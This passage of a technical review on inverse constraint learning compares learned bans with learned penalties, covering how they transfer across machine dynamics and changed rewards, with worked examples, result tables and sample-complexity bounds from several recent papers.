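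Qadri and colleagues tested how far the result holds without an exact solver by simulating two cars that had to drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1 while disturbances pushed them. The state was the car's position and heading. The agile car could reverse at up to 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest disturbance could push it, about 0.85. The less agile car could reverse at only 0.1 and turn less than half as fast, so it had to start avoiding the obstacle much earlier.

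The researchers computed the true tubes on a grid of 8 million states. They ran the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues for five rounds on about 200 demonstrations for each car. The learned forbidden regions looked similar to the tubes, and the less agile car's region was larger. The agile car's tube was close to the obstacle, which may explain why earlier experiments with agile robots seemed to recover the failure set.

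The evidence for a match with the tube is mainly visual. The paper also reports accuracy, precision and recall, but the caption describes these as comparisons with the failure set. The network's costs were limited to between −1 and 1, so the researchers could not look for infinite costs and instead counted a state as forbidden if its cost was above 0.6. They attribute the errors to gaps in the demonstrations. More tasks would have helped, but each one requires training another policy in every round.

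*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, by Yang and Sibai (2025), applies the idea by training a control barrier function on states that a learned constraint has labelled safe or unsafe. A control barrier function marks out a set of states that a controller can always stay inside. A safety filter uses it to keep the system in that set while changing the controller's actions as little as possible. For an inverted pendulum, the learned constraint correctly labelled most of the failure states and also the states that lead to failure, as the theorem predicts.

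The table compares filters trained on the learned labels with filters trained on the true ones. The figures are percentages of test runs.

| System | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Success, learned labels | Success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop anywhere | 0.0 | 0.0 | 80.6 | 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 | 0.6 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Car | 1.8 | 0.3 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
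| Quadrotor | 17.1 | 1.5 | 77.2 | 98.0 |

The learned labels were nearly as good as the true ones for the pendulum and the car but much worse for the quadrotor. Part of that gap came from a shortcut in training. Without it, the quadrotor's collision rate was 9.3 per cent. The experiments also confirm that coverage matters. For the robot that can stop anywhere, the tube equals the failure set, and the method found the obstacle correctly. But it also marked distant areas as unsafe because the expert had stayed near the obstacle. The results were highly sensitive to the cut-off between safe and unsafe scores.

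### Using the constraint on a different machine

A tube depends on what the machine can do, so a constraint learned on one machine may not suit another. Qadri and colleagues derive, but do not test, the consequences for machines that differ only in how strongly they can steer, accelerate or brake. A more agile machine has a smaller tube, and the tube of a perfectly agile machine is just the failure set.

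Suppose we learn a constraint from a car approaching a wall on an icy road, where it can brake at only 2 metres per second squared and needs 100 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If we apply that constraint on a dry road, the car must start braking 100 metres from the wall, although 25 would be enough. If it starts 50 metres away at that speed, no policy satisfies the constraint, even though the car could stop in time.

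In the other direction, demonstrations from a perfectly agile machine show only where the wall is. By the lemma, a less agile machine constrained to avoid only the wall has the same best policy as it would if constrained to avoid its own tube. But it still has to learn how early to brake, and the tube would have supplied that information. Qadri and colleagues compare the tube to a value function and the failure set to a reward, because a value function makes a good policy easier to find but is harder to transfer.

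Their lemma suggests that a constraint learned from a moderately agile machine would not make a less agile one too cautious, although they conclude that it would. The learned tube contains the failure set and lies inside the less agile machine's own tube. Any policy that keeps the less agile machine safe stays out of both tubes, so the constraint rules out nothing useful. For example, a car that starts braking 100 metres from the wall on ice never comes within the dry-road stopping distance for its current speed. An exactly recovered tube also can't make another machine unsafe, because it always contains the failure set. The risk in transfer is excessive caution, unless learning errors have left out part of the failure set.

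Qadri and colleagues propose recovering the failure set itself by learning a constraint under each of several dynamics and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. This would also remove false constraints on any state that at least one set of demonstrations covers. But if the machines differ only in agility, their tubes are nested, so the intersection is the smallest tube. Combining the constraints from the icy and dry roads still forbids being within 25 metres of the wall at 20 metres per second. The proposal therefore needs a very agile machine or machines with different strengths, such as one that brakes well and another that steers well. It would also permit a state that should be forbidden if any one of the constraints missed it.

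They also suggest limiting what the constraint can depend on. If the car's constraint may depend on distance but not on speed, slow cars will show that every distance greater than zero is safe, and only the wall remains forbidden. Like the restriction to state-only rewards, this can go wrong. If the real rule were a speed limit near the wall, a constraint based on distance alone could not express it.

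### When the reward is unknown too

So far, the reward has been known and the constraint unknown. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the reverse case and show that even a known constraint makes a reward harder to identify. In their example, a soft-optimal expert takes the better of two actions 88 per cent of the time when there is no limit. If the expert may take that action at most 75 per cent of the time, it takes it exactly 75 per cent of the time.

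An observer who ignores the limit sees odds of three to one and infers a difference of $\log 3$, or about 1.10. If the observer knows about the limit, they can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.10, since any stronger preference would lead to the same behaviour. In general, if a constraint is *active*, meaning that the expert's cost is exactly at the limit, adding any positive multiple of that cost to the reward leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged. The feasible reward set then includes these rewards as well as those that differ by potential shaping.

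The extra ambiguity matters as soon as the limit changes. If it rises to 95 per cent, an expert with a difference of 1.10 still takes the better action 75 per cent of the time, but one with a difference of 2 takes it 88 per cent of the time and one with a difference of 5 takes it 95 per cent of the time, the new limit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward is guaranteed to work for every limit and every slight change in the transitions only if it equals the true reward up to a constant. Restricting the reward to a few features can still achieve this, but now only if no combination of the features can be built from potential shaping and the constraint costs together. For example, the condition fails if the features include "uses the bridge" and the constraint limits use of the bridge.

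If both the reward and the constraint are unknown, a dislike of the bridge explains the courier's trips just as well as a ban on it would. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, by Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), tries to learn both from a mixture of experts who share a constraint but have different preferences. The method estimates which group each demonstration belongs to, fits reward weights for each group with the maximum entropy gradient, and adds forbidden states one at a time, as Scobee and Sastry did. The user must choose the number of groups in advance.

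In a 6-by-6 grid, one group liked grass, the other liked rocks, and water was forbidden to both. From ten demonstrations of each kind, the method found the groups' main preferences and the forbidden water squares. It also marked other squares as forbidden that no demonstration had visited. In a test over 50 sets of demonstrations, 87 per cent of the states it marked as forbidden were actually forbidden, and it found 96 per cent of all forbidden states. Treating everyone as a single group gave 86 and 94 per cent, so separating the preferences barely changed the learned constraint.

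The method can separate preferences from bans only because its rewards depend on terrain. If the experts avoid one patch of grass but cross others, a dislike of grass cannot explain it. But the experts never crossed any water. The method gave water a negative weight and also forbade it, and the demonstrations could not show how much of the avoidance was due to each.

As Kim and colleagues describe it, the 2023 method of Lindner and colleagues avoids this question by treating all unseen behaviour as unsafe and allowing the learner to use only mixtures of the demonstrated policies. A mixture's expected cost is the weighted average of its members' costs, so if every demonstrated policy stays within the limit, every mixture does too, regardless of what the costs are or what the experts wanted. The guarantee applies to the average over many runs, but mixtures also satisfy a hard constraint if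 no demonstrated policy ever violates it.

The learner still needs a reward for its own new task, but it doesn't have to know the experts' rewards. However, it can only combine behaviors that the experts demonstrated. A courier's apprentice who has seen only the main road and the lane could combine them in any proportion, but could not deliver a parcel to a house on the coast.

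## Constraints compared with learned penalties

Learning a constraint means searching for a constraint, a multiplier and a policy, whereas learning a reward means searching for only a reward and a policy. But the multiplier turns the constraint into a penalty on the reward, so if only the penalty matters, an ordinary reward-learning algorithm could learn it directly.

### Absorbing the multiplier into the cost

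In the three-level problem, the cost $c$ and the multiplier $\lambda$ appear only as the product $\lambda c$. Suppose that whenever the class $\mathcal C$ contains a cost, it also contains every non-negative multiple of that cost. Every product $\lambda c$ is then itself a member of $\mathcal C$, so we can drop the multiplier without losing any solutions:

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\;\min_\pi\;\big[V_{r-c}(\pi_E)-V_{r-c}(\pi)\big].$$

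This is the usual game for learning a reward, except that the known part $r$ stays fixed. In the courier example, the bridge has a reward of 3 and the main road has a reward of 1. Giving the bridge a cost of 1 with a multiplier of 2.5 has the same effect as giving it a cost of 2.5 with no multiplier, because both reduce its reward to 0.5.

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) proved this equivalence in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The condition on $\mathcal C$ excludes classifiers whose costs lie between 0 and 1, such as the one that Anwar and colleagues trained. A penalty of at most 1 would leave the bridge with a reward of at least 2, so without a multiplier it could not explain why the courier takes the main road. A network with non-negative, unbounded outputs meets the condition, but the regret guarantee of Kim and colleagues then no longer applies,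 because it requires a bounded class of costs. Hugessen and colleagues point out that this guarantee often fails for deep networks anyway.

The equivalence concerns the value of the game, so training on the final penalty can still produce the wrong policy. Constrained reinforcement learning sometimes requires a policy that randomises, as with the courier who may use the bridge on only a quarter of trips. With a penalty of exactly 2, the bridge and the main road are equally good, so a policy that always uses the bridge does as well as one that uses it on a quarter of trips. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy does equally well against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play leaves the opponent nothing to exploit.

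*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the available moves at random gives each place a third of the time. No fixed set of rewards for the three places reliably produces this policy. If one region has a higher reward than the other, the best policy never visits the other. If both regions have lower rewards than the base, the robot spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the regions. If both have higher rewards than the base, it never returns there. If all three rewards are equal, every policy is optimal, including those that break the rule. Calvo-Fullana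 and colleagues solve the problem by continuing to adjust the multipliers while the robot works, so that the reward for a region rises when the robot has spent too little time there.

An entropy bonus removes such ties. A penalty of 3.10 then keeps a soft-optimal courier within the limit, but that value is right only for the current rewards. If the bridge's reward rises from 3 to 4 and the penalty stays the same, the courier uses the bridge on 47.5 per cent of trips, almost twice the limit.

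### A simpler algorithm

Hugessen and colleagues turned the two-level problem into an algorithm by adapting the maximum-likelihood method of Zeng and colleagues. It repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy in a simulator that does not enforce the constraint, and record the states, actions and known rewards.
2. Update one network that estimates future reward and another that estimates future cost.
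3. Update the policy to favour actions with a high estimated reward minus estimated cost.
4. After a number of policy updates, raise the learned cost where the learner goes and lower it where the expert goes.

The basic version has a single value network for reward and cost together, and it clips the cost to between 0 and 20. Clipping technically breaks the condition on $\mathcal C$, and it can also stop the network from learning, because a clipped output has no gradient. The full version instead shrinks negative outputs towards zero and discourages large costs on the expert's own behaviour. Its cost network maximises

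$$\mathbb E_\pi[c]-\mathbb E_{\pi_E}[c]-0.1\,\mathbb E_{\pi_E}[c^2].$$

The last term applies only to the demonstrations, whose cost should be zero if the expert is safe. The cost can grow as large as necessary elsewhere.

The full version also uses the separate networks in step 2, because the known reward is fixed while the cost keeps changing. It periodically resets the last layer of some networks, because a network trained for a long time on one objective can become slow to learn another, and early in training the learner trains mostly on the unconstrained reward.

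The experiments used the five simulated-robot tasks from the 2022 benchmark of Liu, Luo and colleagues, with five runs of 5 million steps per task. The main baseline was the benchmark's version of Anwar and colleagues' method, which adjusts a Lagrange multiplier. The other baseline was the adversarial method, which has no multiplier. Hugessen and colleagues measured the percentage of test runs with a violation and the reward collected before the first violation. They summarised each measure across the tasks with four statistics, including the mean and median.

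The basic version had a significantly lower violation rate than the multiplier method on three of the four statistics, and its rewards were generally higher, though not always significantly. The full version had significantly higher rewards on all four statistics and again had a significantly lower violation rate on three. Most of the improvement over the basic version came from replacing clipping with the penalty on expert costs. Separate networks and resets helped a little when used together, but neither helped alone.

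Hugessen and colleagues also trained on half-cheetah demonstrations of which 20, 50 or 80 per cent contained a violation. The adversarial baseline earned no reward before its first violation. The full version and the multiplier method both kept violations close to zero. The full version earned more reward than the multiplier method, but the difference was significant only at 20 per cent.

These results show that a multiplier is unnecessary for good performance on the original task. They are weaker evidence that removing it caused the improvement, because the two methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms to train their policies. When Hugessen and colleagues ran the multiplier method with the same algorithm as their own method, none of the six settings they tried worked consistently. Their own method needed little task-specific tuning (only the cost network's learning rate),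 but its results varied widely between runs.

A follow-up, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, tried the method in Duckietown, a miniature town for small robot cars. The known reward was for speed, and the learner had to infer from an automatic driver's trajectories that it should stay in the right-hand lane. A policy trained on a hand-designed reward and one that learned the whole reward from scratch mostly stayed in the lane but barely moved. The policy with a learned penalty drove well, and on the larger track it spent nearly twice as much time in the lane as a policy trained on speed alone. It still left the lane more often than the two slow policies, but it was a useful compromise between speed and lane-keeping. On a real robot, it completed a few turns without any special preparation for the change from simulation.

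### When the rewards change

The difference between a penalty and a ban matters most when an agent has a new task. Suppose a short route through a particular state gives a reward of 10, another route gives 9, and the expert takes the second route. A ban on the state explains this choice, and so does a penalty of 1.5, which reduces the short route's total to 8.5.

If the second route later yields a reward of only 8, an agent that obeys the ban still takes it. The penalised agent takes the short route through the state, because that route is worth 8.5 even after the penalty. The demonstrations support both explanations equally well.

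A larger penalty would have worked, but the demonstrations do not determine how large it should be. With a penalty of $p$, the best policy on the original task earns the larger of $10-p$ and 9, so the expert earns less than the best policy only when $p$ is less than 1. Every penalty of 1 or more solves the two-level problem equally well.

The size of the penalty depends on the training. Step 4 raises it only while the learner still takes the short route more often than the expert. A learner that always chooses the best route stops taking the short route as soon as the penalty exceeds 1. A soft-optimal learner still takes it on 38 per cent of trips when the penalty is 1.5, so the penalty continues to rise, but ever more slowly. At a penalty of 8, it takes the short route about once in 1,000 trips. Longer training can therefore leave a wider safety margin without any new evidence about how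 strongly the expert objects to the state.

### Reward correction and constraint inference

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) formally compared the two approaches in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In *reward correction*, the learner looks for a term $\Delta r$ that makes the expert optimal for $r+\Delta r$ with no constraint. In *constraint inference*, it looks for a cost $c$ that makes the expert optimal for $r$ when $c$ defines the constraint.

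Each approach has its own feasible set. The table gives the conditions for belonging to each set, where $Q$ is the value of taking an action and then following the expert, and $V$ is the value of following the expert from the start. The subscripts show whether the value counts corrected reward or cost.

| Action | Feasible correction | Feasible cost |
|---|---|---|
| The expert takes it | $Q_{r+\Delta r}=V_{r+\Delta r}$ | $Q_c=V_c$ |
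| The expert avoids it, although it would earn more reward | $Q_{r+\Delta r}\le V_{r+\Delta r}$ | $Q_c>V_c$ |
| The expert avoids it, and it would earn no more reward | $Q_{r+\Delta r}\le V_{r+\Delta r}$ | $Q_c\le V_c$ |

In the two-route example, the short route would earn 1 more than the expert's route, so its constraint cost must be higher, though the difference can be any size. A reward correction must lower the short route's reward by at least 1 relative to the expert's route. Corrections can be positive, so either a penalty of 1.5 on the short route or a bonus of 1.5 on the expert's route would work.

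The last condition for costs keeps the constraint small. For example, it rules out a ban on the courier's slow coast road. The conditions hold for hard constraints, and for soft ones if the expert is deterministic.

Yue and colleagues then asked how much data it takes to estimate each set. Their learner can query any state and action, and it receives a sample of the next state and of what the expert would do. The aim is for every member of the true set to lie within $\varepsilon$ of a member of the estimated set, and the reverse. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards of at most $R_{\max}$, the numbers of samples that are enough for a correction and a cost are, apart from logarithmic factors,

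$$n_{\Delta r}=\frac{4\gamma^2R_{\max}^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_c=\frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}.$$

The bound for costs has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is about 11 for a discount factor of 0.7 and 10,000 for 0.99. The learner needs more data because it must work out which avoided actions would have earned more reward than the expert's. This is hardest when the advantage is tiny, and $\sigma$ grows as the smallest non-zero advantage shrinks. The comparison is only suggestive, because both formulas are upper bounds and an error of $\varepsilon$ in a cost may not matter as much as the same error in a reward.

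### What transfers

Yue and colleagues prove that, under hard constraints, an accurately learned cost keeps the agent from every forbidden action that would earn more than the expert's choice in both the old and new environments, since no change in rewards can outweigh such a constraint. The guarantee does not cover forbidden actions that would earn more only in the new environment.

A reward correction has no such guarantee. Yue and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of two columns and five rows. The goal at the top of the left column gives a reward of 10, a forbidden square blocks the direct way up, and the discount factor is 0.7. A correction of −3 on the forbidden square is enough to explain the expert's detour. From the square below the forbidden one, going up is worth $-3+0.7\times7=1.9$ and going round is worth 2.40. If the goal's reward doubles, going up is worth $-3+0.7\times14=6.8$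 and going round only 4.80. Their version of the new environment also adds random moves, which reduce the value of going round to 4.05.

A soft constraint is less reliable. Changes in the reward still don't affect the learned cost, but it can be too small once the transitions change. Suppose the true cost of a state is 1 and the limit is 0.8, ignoring discounting. A learned cost of 0.85 correctly rules out a route that always passes through the state. If the agent misses the state one time in ten in a new environment, the route's true expected cost is 0.9, which is still over the limit. Its expected cost under the learned value is only 0.765, so the route is wrongly allowed. The learner has the same difficulty with penalties, because it can infer from the expert's refusal that the cost is too high, but not by how much.

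A constraint that forbids too much is safe but wasteful, so Yue and colleagues also bound how much performance a policy can lose in a new environment when the learned cost is imperfect. The bound assumes that the true constraint stays the same and the policy keeps exploring. It is small when the transitions are similar and the learned cost already works well with the new reward. One of its constants worsens exponentially as rewards or the planning horizon grow, so the theorem is more useful for identifying which factors affect the loss than for predicting its size.

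The experiments matched the theory on both training and transfer. In four 7-by-7 gridworlds, policies trained with reward corrections learned faster in the original environment. The researchers then doubled the chance of a random move from 5 to 10 per cent and raised the goal's reward from 1 to 2, 7, 7 and 15 respectively. After these changes, the policies trained with corrections entered forbidden squares, while those trained with learned costs became safe and approached the expert's reward.

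Multiplying a reward by 15 is a severe test of a fixed-size penalty, but the correction also failed after smaller changes. In one gridworld with a soft constraint, it remained safe when the goal's reward rose from 1 to 1.4 but became unsafe at 1.6. The learned cost remained safe up to 2, the highest value tested. On a simulated half-cheetah, the researchers increased the rewards by only 10 per cent and added a little noise to the robot's observations. The correction again learned faster at first but did not prevent violations after the change, whereas the learned cost transferred better. This test had three runs. It used the basic version of the algorithm by Hugessen and colleagues, and the full version might have done better.

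### Learning a penalty and using it as a constraint

Hugessen and colleagues argue that their simplification does not make transfer worse, because the learned function is a cost up to a scale factor. An agent with a new task can treat this function as a constraint and find a new multiplier. Yue and colleagues criticise a different procedure, which adds the old penalty unchanged to the new reward.

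In the two-route example, if we treat the penalty of 1.5 as a cost and set the limit to zero, the multiplier rises until the agent stops taking the short route. The original size of the penalty therefore no longer matters. When the second route has a reward of 8, the agent stops taking the short route once the multiplier exceeds 1.33, which raises the penalty above 2.

Using the learned function as a constraint works less well if the function gives bonuses or assigns costs to safe states. A bonus for the second route explains the old behaviour, but it forbids nothing when used as a constraint. A neural network may also assign small positive costs to safe states, which a limit of zero would forbid. Someone then has to choose a higher limit, and a limit that is too high would permit real violations. Keeping costs non-negative and close to zero on the demonstrations reduces both problems, which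 is another reason to prefer the full version of the algorithm.

*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) also combines the two approaches. The method learns a reward from demonstrations as the sum of a task reward and a task-independent remainder, then uses the remainder as a constraint when the robot has a new objective. The designer doesn't have to specify the original task reward.

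If an agent will repeat the expert's task, the simpler training is a good reason to learn a penalty and keep it as a penalty. If the agent will be given new rewards, the evidence favours using a constraint at the end, whichever method was used to learn it. Both choices still require practice in the environment, and Zhang and colleagues object that this practice can itself be unsafe. Hugessen and colleagues suggest that their reduction would make it easier to borrow reward-learning methods that need only recorded data. Qadri and colleagues showed that an explicit constraint can depend on the dynamics of the system that supplied the demonstrations, so it may not transfer to a different machine.

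### Which rules are prices

A ban is the better explanation only if the expert's rule is a ban. Suppose the state on the short route is instead a toll booth that charges 1.5. If the second route yields 8, the expert would pay the toll and earn 8.5, so the penalised agent is right and the agent that obeys a ban loses 0.5. If the second route yields only 2, that loss grows to 6.5.

A large enough benefit justifies more tolls, fuel, wear and discomfort. Shah and colleagues describe a similar preference in drivers who accept a longer route for pleasant scenery, and contrast it with speed limits and lane boundaries, which apply to every driver. Kim and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. These rules work as prohibitions, because a larger benefit does not justify breaking them. A driver with a more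 valuable delivery still may not speed, and a robot with a more urgent task still should not break plates.

Some rules fit neither description. A monthly emissions allowance limits a total, so the penalty needed to enforce it rises as the work becomes more profitable, just as the multiplier does for the courier's bridge. Other limits depend on the circumstances. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, the right constraint for merging onto a motorway varies with the traffic, the road and the weather. A driver may even have to cross a lane boundary to get round a fallen tree. A ban without that exception would stop the car at the tree, while too small a penalty might let it cross whenever the traffic is slow.

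Demonstrations with different known rewards can help distinguish a finite penalty from an absolute constraint. If an optimal expert still takes the second route when its reward is 8, any penalty on the short route must be at least 2. If the expert still avoids the short route when the second route's reward is 1, any penalty must be at least 9. If the expert instead switches to the short route when the second route's reward is 8, the penalty is between 1 and 2. Villin and colleagues vary the dynamics for a similar reason, to separate rewards that look the same in one environment. No finite set of refusals can prove that a constraint is absolute, but each one extends the range of rewards over which a learner can safely treat it as absolute.
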